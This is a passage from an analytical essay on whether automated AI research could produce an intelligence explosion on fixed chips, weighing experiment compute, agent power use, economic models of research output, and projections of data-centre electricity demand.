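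Neither estimate deserves much confidence. The data contain only 27 observations, one per company per year, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. The biggest weakness is the figure for research compute. Whitfill and Wu relied on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied this ratio to every company in every year. The number of near-frontier experiments therefore never changes in their data, so they warn that the second estimate "could be badly wrong". The ratio also fits poorly with Denain and Wu's finding that final training runs took less than a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute in the same year.

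Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed on whether experiment compute is a bottleneck. They want companies to report how much of their research spending goes to people, experiments, and the compute that runs AI researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* leaves experiment compute out of its model but says it could limit progress.

In Whitfill and Wu's second model, AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips can run a growing number of useful experiments only if they keep getting better at learning from small ones. Better algorithms don't increase E, because they make experiments and full training runs more efficient by the same factor. A high but constant x doesn't make E grow either.

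### Reasons to expect a higher ceiling

Much of the pessimism about experiments comes from a study of American factories. Oberfield and Raval (2014) estimated that σ between labour and capital in manufacturing was 0.7, which gives a ceiling of 5 with equal weights. Epoch AI used this figure to argue that a software explosion could end before software became ten times more efficient. Forethought replies that such studies are hard to do well and typically cover only about a twofold change in the ratio of labour to capital. An explosion would change that ratio by a factor of thousands or more, and nobody has tested the formula over that range.

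Estimates of σ also tend to be higher over longer periods. The economist Chad Jones has suggested that firms can't use a sudden influx of workers well at first, but eventually invent ways of working that suit the larger workforce. Forethought thinks fast AI researchers might adjust in days or weeks. This seems optimistic if the new ways of working have to be tested with experiments, which still take time on the same chips.

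Factory studies count additional workers but not cleverer or faster ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers that Forethought cites, the median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. If that is right, σ can't be as low as 0.61 with equal weights, because better researchers could then make progress at most three times faster. But eight guesses are weak evidence, and people who work in research may overestimate how much talent matters.

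Forethought's most important argument is that researchers need experiments rather than compute itself. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. A sceptic can answer, as in Whitfill and Wu's second model, that only experiments at near-frontier scale are useful. Forethought replies that the number of these experiments the world could run fell over the past decade, because the largest training runs grew much faster than the total supply of AI compute. Yet algorithmic progress didn't slow down, as it should have if such experiments were essential.

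That reply would be stronger if researchers could measure algorithmic progress independently of scale. Some of the progress came from methods that saved more compute as training runs grew, and the number of researchers also rose. The record shows that research can advance with fewer near-frontier experiments relative to demand, but not that it would continue at the same pace if the largest runs stopped growing.

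AI researchers could also get more information from each experiment by designing it better, choosing more promising ideas and stopping a run as soon as it was clearly failing. Forethought adds that these methods have no close equivalent in a washing-machine factory, so the ceiling should be higher in AI research. It considers a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, based partly on conversations with AI researchers.

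Another argument is that a company needs only one route to better AI that avoids large experiments. It might improve the software around a model, such as the tools the model uses, or have the model generate data to train its successor. The production function rules out such a route when σ is below 1, because it treats experiment compute as essential. This is a good objection to using a single σ for all of AI research. But most of the progress in an explosion would have to come from routes that need little experiment compute, and nobody knows how much progress they can produce.

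In principle, enough AI researchers could replace an experiment entirely by doing the neural network's arithmetic themselves. Forethought mentions this only to show that the ceiling isn't absolute. It would be hopeless on real chips, because a model with 100 billion parameters uses about 2×10¹¹ FLOP to write one token. Even if the model needed only one token to do a multiplication, it would use 200 billion times as much computation as the chip would use to do it directly.

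Forethought concludes that σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1, so a shortage of experiment compute would probably matter only in the later stages of an explosion. It gives a 10 to 40% chance that effective training compute could rise at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. Anson Ho gives a 15% chance of progress of the same size. By Forethought's formula, once labour had grown a thousandfold, research would be 32 times as fast at σ = 1 but only 10 times as fast at σ = 0.83, although Forethought thinks the difference between these values would matter little early on.

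### Ideas that work only in small models

Extrapolating from small experiments fails if a method works in a small model but not in a large one. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a recent example from AI safety research. Agents, meaning AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, studied how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97% of the gap over 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. But Anthropic reports that their result "didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models".

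Small experiments can also make a good method look bad. In Sanderson and colleagues' tests, multi-query attention wasted far less compute in the larger model than in the smaller one. Researchers who tested it only in the smaller model would have rejected it, even though it might save compute at the size they cared about.

Laboratories can reduce this risk by testing a method at several sizes and extending the trend. Chan and colleagues point out that scaling laws already allow extrapolation from very small models. But small errors in the slopes lead to large errors in long extrapolations, as they did in Gundlach and colleagues' estimates. A company choosing between two methods can tolerate such errors as long as it picks the better one, though it may still want a larger test before risking a full training run.

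The energy the search needs therefore depends on how reliably small tests identify the best ideas. A company could test 10,000 ideas in runs a hundred-thousandth the size of its largest run, then the best 100 at a thousandth of full size, and the best five at a fiftieth. Each stage would take a tenth of the compute of one full run, so if a full run uses 0.49 terawatt-hours, the whole search would use about 0.15. If small tests couldn't identify the best ideas, and all 10,000 had to be tested at a fiftieth of full size, the search would take as much compute as 200 full runs and use 98 terawatt-hours. A 1-gigawatt data centre would take 11 years to use that much energy.

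These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why both sides can be partly right. Research may need a few large experiments however good the small ones are, and still use far less energy than if every idea needed a large test.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

AI agents have already found improvements with little compute, which is some direct evidence on this question. The best-documented case is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. The model, a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, must reach a loss of 3.28 on a fixed sample of web text. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants set 82 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to under a minute and a half. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, one run now uses less than 0.3 kilowatt-hours, down from 8.4.

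METR (2026), which measures what AI systems can do, estimated that people put about 1,650 hours into these records, worth roughly $250,000 at $150 an hour. Since early 2025, each 1% reduction in training time has taken about 16 hours of work, or $2,500. Two leading contributors, who set 25 of the records between them, each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on compute in total. One of them told METR that the bottleneck was ideas, not compute.

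That is unsurprising when a full test takes less than two minutes, so it is weak evidence about what limits frontier research. The interviews do support the idea that researchers could choose experiments better. One contributor tried about 30 ideas over three days, and most failed. The one that worked cut training time by 3.1%.

METR then gave six AI models the same task, starting from a record of 85.56 seconds set in March 2026. Each agent could spend up to $10,000 over five days and had 32 H100s for its experiments. Claude Opus 4.8 achieved a real improvement of about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 about 1%. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were random variation.

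METR also calculated the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement, which was $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5. The agent was the better choice on smaller budgets and the person on larger ones. These figures are sensitive to METR's estimate of human costs. If a 1% improvement took $1,000 of human work instead of $2,500, the budget for Opus 4.8 would fall to $120.

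Experiments made up about 70 to 90% of the cost of most agent runs. An agent could therefore use more compute than a leading human contributor had paid for across all of their records, for an improvement of at most 1.5%. METR attributes this heavy use to its own set-up, which kept the chips available continuously and probably encouraged waste. Even so, these agents replaced human labour by using more compute, which is the opposite of what an explosion on a fixed stock of chips would need.

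Agents do better when they have much more compute. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), agents worked for two weeks on a version of the contest that let them change only the optimiser (the rule for adjusting parameters), the schedules, the starting values and some other settings. They cut the number of training steps by 2%, from the human record of 2,990 to 2,930. This took about 10,000 runs and 14,000 hours on H200 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, that is about 20 megawatt-hours, slightly more than Byrnes predicts for training a human-level AI from scratch.

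Some speedrun ideas have carried over to much larger models. METR (2026), in an earlier note on the contest, gives the example of Muon, an optimiser that a contestant invented in 2024. Developers later used it to train Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters, about 8,000 times as many as the contest model. This is good evidence that small experiments can produce a method that works at scale, though Muon's adoption doesn't show that it saves as much compute in a large model as in a small one.

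However, Muon was unusual in that it was invented in the contest. In METR's classification of the first 77 records, ideas invented in the contest made training 1.6 times as fast, while ideas imported directly from papers and software libraries made it 6.7 times as fast. The contestants didn't have to do the research behind the imported ideas, some of which may have needed larger experiments.

The agents' gains look less likely than Muon to carry over. The contest's maintainer told METR that he would accept roughly 70% of the agents' ideas, but he called the changes "mostly fiddling with knobs" and of limited use for other models. He rejected some ideas, such as stopping training the moment the loss reached the target, because they depended too closely on that exact target. METR didn't test newer models such as Claude Opus 5, which may do better.

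### Improvements within agents' reach

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare research agents to robots that can pick only the lower apples on a tree. In a simplified form of their model,

share of improvements left = s × e^(−h − g) + (1 − s) × e^(−h)

where s is the share of improvements that agents can find, and h and g measure how much searching people and agents have done. If people do no further work, unlimited searching by agents still leaves a share of 1 − s. If agents can find 30% of the improvements, for example, the other 70% will remain however many agents a company runs.

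In this model, progress stops because the agents aren't good enough, and running the same agents on more chips wouldn't help. A better generation of agents would raise s and find more improvements. But Cunningham and Shetty expect pre-training to be hard for agents to improve, partly because checking whether a change works at scale is expensive. Testing changes to prompts and tools costs much less.

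The researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent test about 700 changes to a small language model over about two days, training it for about five minutes on one H100 each time. About 20 of the changes helped, and together they cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by roughly 11%. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, the runs would have used about 80 kilowatt-hours. Karpathy confirmed that the changes improved nanochat, but that is still a very small model, and he described the work as real improvements rather than groundbreaking research.

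### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google DeepMind, has improved the training of frontier models. Whitfill and Wu report that it found changes that cut the training time of Google's language models by 1%. Cunningham and Shetty report that it made an important piece of code for training Gemini models 23% faster. It also found a better way to schedule jobs, which freed 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity.

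The code already runs in Gemini's training, so the training gain doesn't depend on extrapolating from a small model. AlphaEvolve could find the improvement with little compute because an agent can measure the speed of such code without training a whole model. If energy falls in proportion to time, saving 1% of the training run in the worked example saves about 5 gigawatt-hours, slightly more than DeepSeek-V3's entire final run used.

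However, a company would need 69 such gains in a row to halve its training time, and the same piece of code can't supply them all. If the 23% speed-up accounts for the whole 1%, that code took up only about a twentieth of the training time, so even making it infinitely fast would save about 5%. AlphaEvolve shows that some useful improvements don't require large experiments, but not that such improvements can add up to an intelligence explosion.

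### Anthropic's training-code task

Agents have made much larger gains on a test that Anthropic runs whenever it releases a model. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. It rewrites the code, measures the result and tries again. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

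The comparison between models is impressive, but the 52-fold gain wouldn't carry over to frontier training. Anthropic warns that the gain depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved. Agents in the NanoGPT speedrun started with code that people had been improving for almost two years, and gained at most 1.5%. Frontier laboratories also have strong reasons to remove obvious waste before using hundreds of gigawatt-hours on a training run.

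The chips' peak speed sets another limit. In the worked case, they already run at 40% of that speed, so code that fits them better could make training at most 2.5 times as fast. A larger gain would require lower-precision numbers or a learning method that needs fewer operations. Either could affect what the model learns, so researchers would have to check that the change still worked in larger runs.

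## How much computing power automated researchers would need

Automated research uses compute to run the AI researchers as well as their experiments. An AI system uses electricity for every token it reads or writes, whereas a person can think without using any from the grid. Anthropic says its agents' work takes almost no human time but "still has costs in compute".

If each AI researcher needed the 3.4 kilowatts implied by Carlsmith's estimate for the brain, the 300,000 researchers in the earlier example would use a full gigawatt, leaving no power for experiments. A fixed stock of chips can therefore support an intelligence explosion only if each researcher uses little power or soon uses much less.

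### The power an agent draws

The available figures allow only indirect estimates. Ostrovsky's figure of 0.6 watt-hours for a reply of about 500 tokens implies that an agent writing 50 tokens a second draws about 220 watts. A larger model would draw more, and an agent waiting for a test to finish would draw less, so 0.1 to 1 kilowatt per agent is a reasonable first assumption. On that assumption, a company running 30,000 agents at once would need 3 to 30 megawatts, at most about 3% of the capacity of Colossus 2.

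Agent use at OpenAI suggests a higher figure. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the median member of its research organisation was using more than $600 of agent inference a day, at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers, and the 90th percentile was more than $7,000. The average must be at least $940, since a tenth of the researchers use at least $7,000 and another four tenths use at least $600. Agents did 3.1 eight-hour days of work, or about 25 hours, for every day of human work, so an hour of agent work cost at least $38. At $3 an hour for an H100, roughly the price behind nanochat's $73 training run, $38 would rent about 12 chips drawing 17 kilowatts.

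The true figure is probably well below 17 kilowatts, because OpenAI's prices also cover profit and the cost of developing the models, and newer chips do more work per watt. Anthropic's safety project used 800 agent-hours and cost $18,000, or $22.50 an hour, which is about 10 kilowatts by the same method. That cost presumably included experiments. If experiments made up 70 to 90% of it, as in METR's speedrun tests, the agent itself used 1 to 3 kilowatts.

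| Basis of the estimate | Power per agent | 30,000 agents | A million agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| First assumption | 0.1 to 1 kW | 3 to 30 MW | 0.1 to 1 GW |
| Anthropic's safety project, without experiments | 1 to 3 kW | 30 to 90 MW | 1 to 3 GW |
| Carlsmith's estimate for the brain | 3.4 kW | 100 MW | 3.4 GW |
| OpenAI's agent use, at its list prices | 17 kW | 510 MW | 17 GW |

One large data centre could run 30,000 agents under any of these estimates. A million agents might need anywhere from a small part of one large data centre to nine times OpenAI's entire capacity at the end of 2025, depending on the estimate. An agent may work faster than a human researcher on some tasks and be unable to do others at all, so the number of agents alone is a poor measure of how much research they can do.

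### Two limits on research output

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, by Karthik Tadepalli of the research centre GovAI, models a company whose human staff and chips stay fixed. Most earlier models treat research effort as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

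His model divides research into many tasks. Capability, written α, is the share of those tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is the research output per unit of compute on the tasks AI can do. Multiplying efficiency by the stock of chips gives X, the number of human researchers that the AI systems are worth on those tasks. With L human researchers, total research output is

R = [α^(1/σ) × X^ρ + (1 − α)^(1/σ) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

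Here σ measures how easily one research task can replace another, and Tadepalli sets it at 0.61. The formula holds while people do only the tasks that AI can't. If AI can do more tasks than the chips can handle well, people go back to helping with those tasks, and output is L + X.

The table shows total output as a multiple of what the human staff would produce alone.

| Share of tasks AI can do | 10 AI researchers per person | 100 per person | 1,000 per person | Unlimited |
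|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3 | 5.5 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 11 | 68 | 207 | 367 |
| 99% | 11 | 101 | 959 | 134,000 |

If AI can do only half the tasks, increasing the number of AI researchers from 10 per person to 1,000 raises output by barely a third. The human staff are still doing the other half at the old speed, and everything waits for them. Economists call this the Baumol effect. Output can't exceed

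L ÷ (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

however efficient the AI systems become. Efficiency gains alone therefore run out, unless the share of work left to people keeps shrinking fast enough.

Better capability alone also fails, but because the same chips have to cover more tasks. With 10 AI researchers per person, raising the share of tasks AI can do from 90% to 99% adds nothing. Output can't exceed the combined labor of human and AI researchers, L + X, and X doesn't grow unless efficiency improves. Since each new idea is harder to find than the last, a research workforce of constant size makes slower and slower progress. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth among the AI researchers.

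More chips could also increase the AI workforce, but they would use more electricity. Suppose that each doubling of research raises efficiency by a factor of only 1.74. To double its AI workforce with each doubling of research, the company would need 15% more chips each time, and 15% more power if the chips are no more energy-efficient.

### The two conditions

An explosion on fixed chips needs two rates of return to exceed 1:

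efficiency returns = g_ν ÷ g_R

capability returns = (k × s × g_h) ÷ ((1 − σ) × g_R)

The first is the same kind of quantity as r, the returns to software research, but measures the compute needed to run AI systems instead of the compute needed to train them. The second measures how fast the limit set by human work rises. Tadepalli estimates the inputs from recent data:

| Input | Baseline | Range |
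|---|---|---|
| g_ν, growth in efficiency | 0.92 a year (2.5-fold) | 0.42 to 2.02 |
| g_R, growth in research staff | 0.86 a year (2.4-fold) | 0.64 to 1.15 |
| g_h, growth in the length of task AI can do | 1.93 a year (6.9-fold) | 1.57 to 2.36 |
| s, share of that growth due to software | 0.46 | 0.31 to 0.71 |
| k, how quickly long tasks become rare | 1.31 | 0.52 to 1.87 |
| σ, ease of replacing one task with another | 0.61 | 0 to 0.83 |

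The growth rates are natural logarithms, so that one can be divided by another. Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates capability from METR's "time horizon". A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes 50% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs to do them. The time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. With k at 1.31, each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before.

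That figure for k comes from 15 tasks that took people more than four hours, the longest of which took 18.5 hours. METR already puts Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more, so the model extrapolates almost entirely beyond its data. Real research projects can last months, and if long tasks are more common than the fitted curve implies, AI will take over the remaining work more slowly. The conclusion about capability is fairly robust to this, because using the lowest k in the table would reduce the capability returns from 3.45 to about 1.4, which is still above 1.

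### Results of the simulation

Tadepalli drew values for all six inputs at random from their ranges 200,000 times:

| | Baseline | 95% interval | Share of draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both | | | 49% |

The 49% is the share of draws counted as explosions, and Tadepalli warns against reading it as the probability of an explosion. It depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. The model also leaves out compute for training and experiments, and a shortage of either kind could stop an explosion in a draw counted as one.

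The model also leaves out some things that could make an explosion more likely. In the model, people always do some of the tasks, so it can't represent fully automated research. It also treats any improvement on a task AI can already do as a gain in efficiency, so an AI system that became far better than any person at choosing research directions would count as the equivalent of more AI researchers.

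Efficiency was the lower of the two returns in 80% of draws, so a shortage of AI labour looks like a bigger obstacle than the tasks AI can't do. Even at the baseline return of 1.07, doubling all the research done so far would eventually speed up progress by only about 5%. At 0.45, the bottom of the interval, the AI workforce could keep pace only if the company increased its chips by 46% with every doubling of research.

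Efficiency growth is also the largest source of uncertainty. Knowing it exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether a draw produces an explosion, while knowing all five other inputs would remove 24%. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

### The falling price of a fixed ability

The baseline for efficiency growth is a weighted average of four estimates. Dividing each by the growth in research staff shows how much depends on the weights:

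| Source | Weight | Yearly gain | Efficiency returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of running models at a fixed score | 1/2 | 3.2-fold | 1.36 |
| Compute to train language models | 1/6 | 2.7-fold | 1.15 |
| Compute to train image recognition | 1/6 | 2.5-fold | 1.07 |
| Training gains that don't depend on scale | 1/6 | 1.1-fold | 0.10 |

Only the first, from *The Price of Progress* (2025) by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, is about running a model. The paper tracked the price of reaching a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, with models that anyone can download. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, about 1.3-fold a year, it attributed a 3.22-fold yearly fall in price to better algorithms, with a 90% interval of 1.54 to 6.75.

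If the power per agent fell at that rate, an agent that drew 1 kilowatt would draw 310 watts after a year and under 100 watts after two. A gigawatt could then run ten million agents instead of one million. But the figure covers only a small set of models from April 2024 to November 2025. Prices are also an imperfect guide to energy use, because sellers can lower them by cutting their profits.

Leaving out the last estimate in the table would raise the baseline efficiency returns from 1.07 to 1.26. That estimate is what remains of the gains measured by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues after removing those that grew with the size of the training run. It could arguably be left out, since it measures training efficiency between 2012 and 2023 and automated researchers need efficient inference now. But it is the only one of the four estimates meant to exclude the effect of larger training runs,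 which a company with a fixed supply of chips couldn't do.

The choice of research input matters as much. Tadepalli uses the growth of staff at leading companies. Also counting compute for experiments raises g_R to 1.15 and lowers the efficiency returns to 0.8. Using the 23% yearly growth of research and engineering staff across the whole sector instead would raise the returns to 4.4.

Tadepalli cites an Epoch AI study by Cottier, Snodin and colleagues (2025) that found much larger price falls. The price of a given ability fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score. These figures include the effects of cheaper hardware, changes in pricing, and savings that developers obtained by spending more on training, for instance by training a small model on far more data than the scaling laws recommend. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), also at Epoch AI, estimated that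 cutting inference compute tenfold in this way takes 10 to 100 times as much training compute.

A company that runs many AI researchers can save energy overall by using more of it to train a model that takes less to run. Suppose its agents draw 1 gigawatt, or 8.8 terawatt-hours a year, and the model they run took 0.49 terawatt-hours to train. Training a replacement with ten times the compute would add 4.4 terawatt-hours and save 7.9 a year, so the savings would exceed the extra training energy within seven months. With a hundred times the compute, that would take six years, by which time the replacement would be obsolete. A fall in the energy needed to run an AI researcher may therefore just move some of the energy use from inference to training.

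### Feedback loops and how strong they are

Cunningham and colleagues describe this process as a chain of elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in an input. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms, so the strength of the loop is the product of the elasticities along it. If one elasticity is close to zero, the others can't make up for it.

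After some rearrangement, progress sustains itself without more people or chips if

return to research × research gained from capability × capability gained from software > 1

Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1, because software efficiency and research effort both appear to grow about threefold a year. They set the last factor at 6.5, the number of points by which a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rises when its training compute rises 2.7-fold. The middle factor must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which gives their threshold of 15% more research for each extra point.

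The estimate of the present productivity gain per point, 9%, comes from one comparison. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers faster at all. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent estimated that Claude Mythos Preview had raised their output fourfold. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point. If the gain were 15% a point, staff would have become more than nine times as productive.

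Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Also, staff are only one input to research, so research as a whole would speed up by less. Both points support their conclusion that the loop isn't yet self-sustaining. But the threshold is very sensitive to the rate of software progress. If software improved tenfold a year, as Anson Ho guesses, the return to research would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the present estimate. The result depends mainly on a number that nobody has measured well, as it does in Tadepalli's model.

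They also suggest calculating the middle factor from spending:

research gained from capability = γ × S

S is the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers, and γ measures how many extra copies one more point of capability is worth. Older estimates put γ at 0.15 to 0.3. With the other two factors unchanged, a γ of 0.3 would make the loop self-sustaining only if S exceeded 51%. At 0.15, the loop couldn't sustain itself even if all research spending went on running AI researchers. These estimates of γ combine two studies of different tasks and older models, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that a self-sustaining loop would need a great deal of compute to run AI researchers.

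No public data show what S is today. OpenAI has said that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents rose 100-fold in six months, according to Cunningham and colleagues. A share can't exceed 100%, so the agents' share must have been 1% or less at the start of that period.

A loop could also be strong enough for a while and then weaken, once AI systems have made most of the possible gains in the parts of training they can improve. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts" because AI is likely to help most with work that is easy to check.

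### More compute and faster progress

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) independently derives a similar threshold. It compares how much an improvement in AI raises later research productivity with how much harder it makes the next improvement to find. Only part of the productivity gain carries over, because some gains fail in testing or never reach the next system. If the part that carries over outweighs the added difficulty, improvements get larger from one generation of AI to the next.

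In the simplest version of this model, extra compute speeds up research without changing whether improvements grow. A company could therefore make rapid progress by using more electricity without being in an explosion. It could also be in the early stages of an explosion without visibly accelerating. In practice, compute could also affect the threshold for an explosion, because a shortage of experiments may reduce how much of each gain carries through, as Burtsev accepts.

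The time needed to build each new system also limits how fast an advantage can grow. If the ratio of the two rates is 1.5 and a new generation takes six months, an initial advantage can grow at most 1.5-fold per generation, or 2.25-fold a year, however many AI researchers the company runs. Beyond a certain point, using more power to run AI researchers achieves almost nothing unless the development cycle gets shorter.

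Several companies together may pass the threshold even if none does alone. If two identical companies each have a ratio of 0.7 from their own work and gain another 0.4 from the other's discoveries, the combined ratio is 1.1. The whole industry's compute would then matter, rather than any one company's.

### Evidence from inside the companies

Companies are using far more agents than at the start of 2026. Until June, agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for fewer total hours than its people worked. That month, users at the 99th percentile regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work a day, according to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*. At 1 kilowatt per agent, 60 hours of work takes 60 kilowatt-hours, about what two American homes use in a day.

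These agents still depend on people. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up a very small part of what the agents wrote. OpenAI reports that experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but its compute had also grown considerably. It expects compute may become a more important limit as agents remove other limits.

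Anthropic has tried to measure automation directly. Its index sorts the company's research and development into 378 kinds of task, weights each by staff time and rates how far AI has taken it over. By this measure, Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings and published only totals, so Tadepalli couldn't use the data. If 26% were the share of tasks AI could do in Tadepalli's model, unlimited AI researchers would raise output only 2.2-fold. But leading a task isn't quite the same as being able to do it alone, and the share is rising quickly.

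Researchers disagree about how much these productivity gains speed up progress. Anthropic has estimated that doubling the overall pace would take a roughly 40-fold increase in staff productivity, about ten times the increase it observes. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that a 40-fold increase would much more than double the pace, and guesses that about fivefold would be enough to double it. If labour and compute are given equal weight in the formula for research with limited experiment compute, Anthropic's estimate corresponds to a σ of about 0.5 and Redwood's to about 0.75.

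Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, accepts that AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, but doubts that the effect is large enough to speed up progress much. The steady rise of the Epoch Capabilities Index since September 2024 supports this view, though the heaviest use of agents may be too recent to have affected released models. Todd also notes that the price of compute may be rising. This could happen because software is improving faster than companies can add chips, which would let each chip do more valuable work, or because there are more customers.

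Outsiders don't have enough information to settle these disputes. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the evidence depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose that companies track, among other things, how researchers divide their time and what share of research spending goes to capital, such as compute, rather than people.

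Cunningham and colleagues ask for data on the training compute of models released since 2024, which would improve estimates of software progress, and for a breakdown of research spending into staff, data, experiments and inference. Ideally, they would also have laboratories give teams random amounts of labour and experiment compute and compare the results. They suggest using AI labour instead of human labour because the experiment would otherwise be expensive. An even cheaper option is for a laboratory to ask its managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

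## What would happen to total energy use

An intelligence explosion could need little extra energy and still lead to a large increase in energy use. Beyond the minimum that the AI researchers, their experiments and the training runs require, total use would depend on what companies and their customers do with each improvement. A data centre that drew a constant 1 gigawatt during a software explosion would use 8.8 terawatt-hours a year, less than 2% of what the world's data centres used in 2025. If the resulting AI systems were cheap and useful, the people using them could easily add far more than 8.8 terawatt-hours a year.

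### The rebound effect

People tend to use a technology more when it becomes more efficient. A rebound effect is a rise in use that offsets the saving, or more than offsets it. The arithmetic is simple:

energy = amount of use ÷ efficiency

Suppose better software and chips make AI ten times as energy-efficient. Total energy use would halve if people used AI five times as much, but double if they used it twenty times as much.

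By the growth rates in Sandberg's 2015 paper *Energy requirements of the singularity*, the amount of computing was growing only slightly faster than its energy efficiency, so computing's energy use was rising by less than 2% a year.

AI use has recently grown faster than AI's energy efficiency. The International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that the energy used per AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year. Yet AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. If the mix of tasks had stayed the same, the number of tasks would have grown at least 15-fold, but the major AI companies reported only three times as many users and five times the revenue.

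The mix of tasks probably changed. Generating a video, reasoning at length or working as an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as writing a short reply. If one task in a thousand came to need a thousand times as much energy, total use would almost double. By contrast, the IEA calculates that answering every conventional internet search with a simple AI reply would take less than 4 terawatt-hours a year. That figure is only roughly comparable with the energy use of AI-focused data centres, which also train models.

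Some of this growth isn't strictly a rebound, because better models would have attracted customers even if efficiency hadn't improved. But whatever caused the demand, companies could not have found enough electricity to do 15 times as much work within a year at the old efficiency.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has observed that AI companies use efficiency gains to train smarter models. If a smarter model earns more money, the company's next compute budget is larger and its energy use rises.

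Sandberg's guess that intelligence will use every available resource extends this behaviour without limit. He also describes a low-energy alternative, the "quiet singularity", which might happen if advanced thinking ran on reversible or quantum computers that use very little energy, or if it only required manipulating high-level symbols. The guess is about how much thinking goes on, whereas the quiet singularity is about how much energy each thought takes. If each thought takes less energy, people have a reason to do more thinking, so total energy use would stay low only if demand ran out or something else, such as a shortage of chips, limited the amount of thinking.

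### World data-centre electricity

So far, the record looks much more like Sandberg's guess than like a quiet singularity. The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* estimates that data centres used 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, about 1.5% of the world's total. The newest projection is in the agency's *World Energy Outlook 2026*, published in November 2026. According to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026), the outlook projects that data centres will use 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, with AI-optimised sites responsible for about three quarters of the increase.

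| Year | Data-centre electricity | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 415 TWh | 12% over the previous five years |
| 2025 | 485 TWh | 17% |
| 2030, projection from earlier in 2026 | 950 TWh | 14% from 2025 |
| 2030, projection from November 2026 | 1,000 TWh | 16% from 2025 |

World electricity demand grew by only 3% in 2025, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. The 2030 figure happens to match Sandberg's 2015 estimate for all general-purpose computing, which included personal devices as well as data centres.

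Epoch AI estimates that software efficiency improves tenfold a year, but total electricity use shows no sign of a saving on that scale. Although the same services would have used far more power without the software gains, efficiency can't be relied on to reduce consumption while demand for AI is still growing.

The projections show fairly steady growth. In the earlier one, AI-focused data centres triple their electricity use between 2025 and 2030, growing about 25% a year, half the 2025 rate. The IEA says that bottlenecks make faster near-term growth less likely, and that demand could be higher after 2030. These figures are a baseline for comparison and are of little use for predicting the effects of an intelligence explosion. Still, the projected increase in annual use, about 500 terawatt-hours, is almost 60 times what a 1-gigawatt data centre uses in a year.

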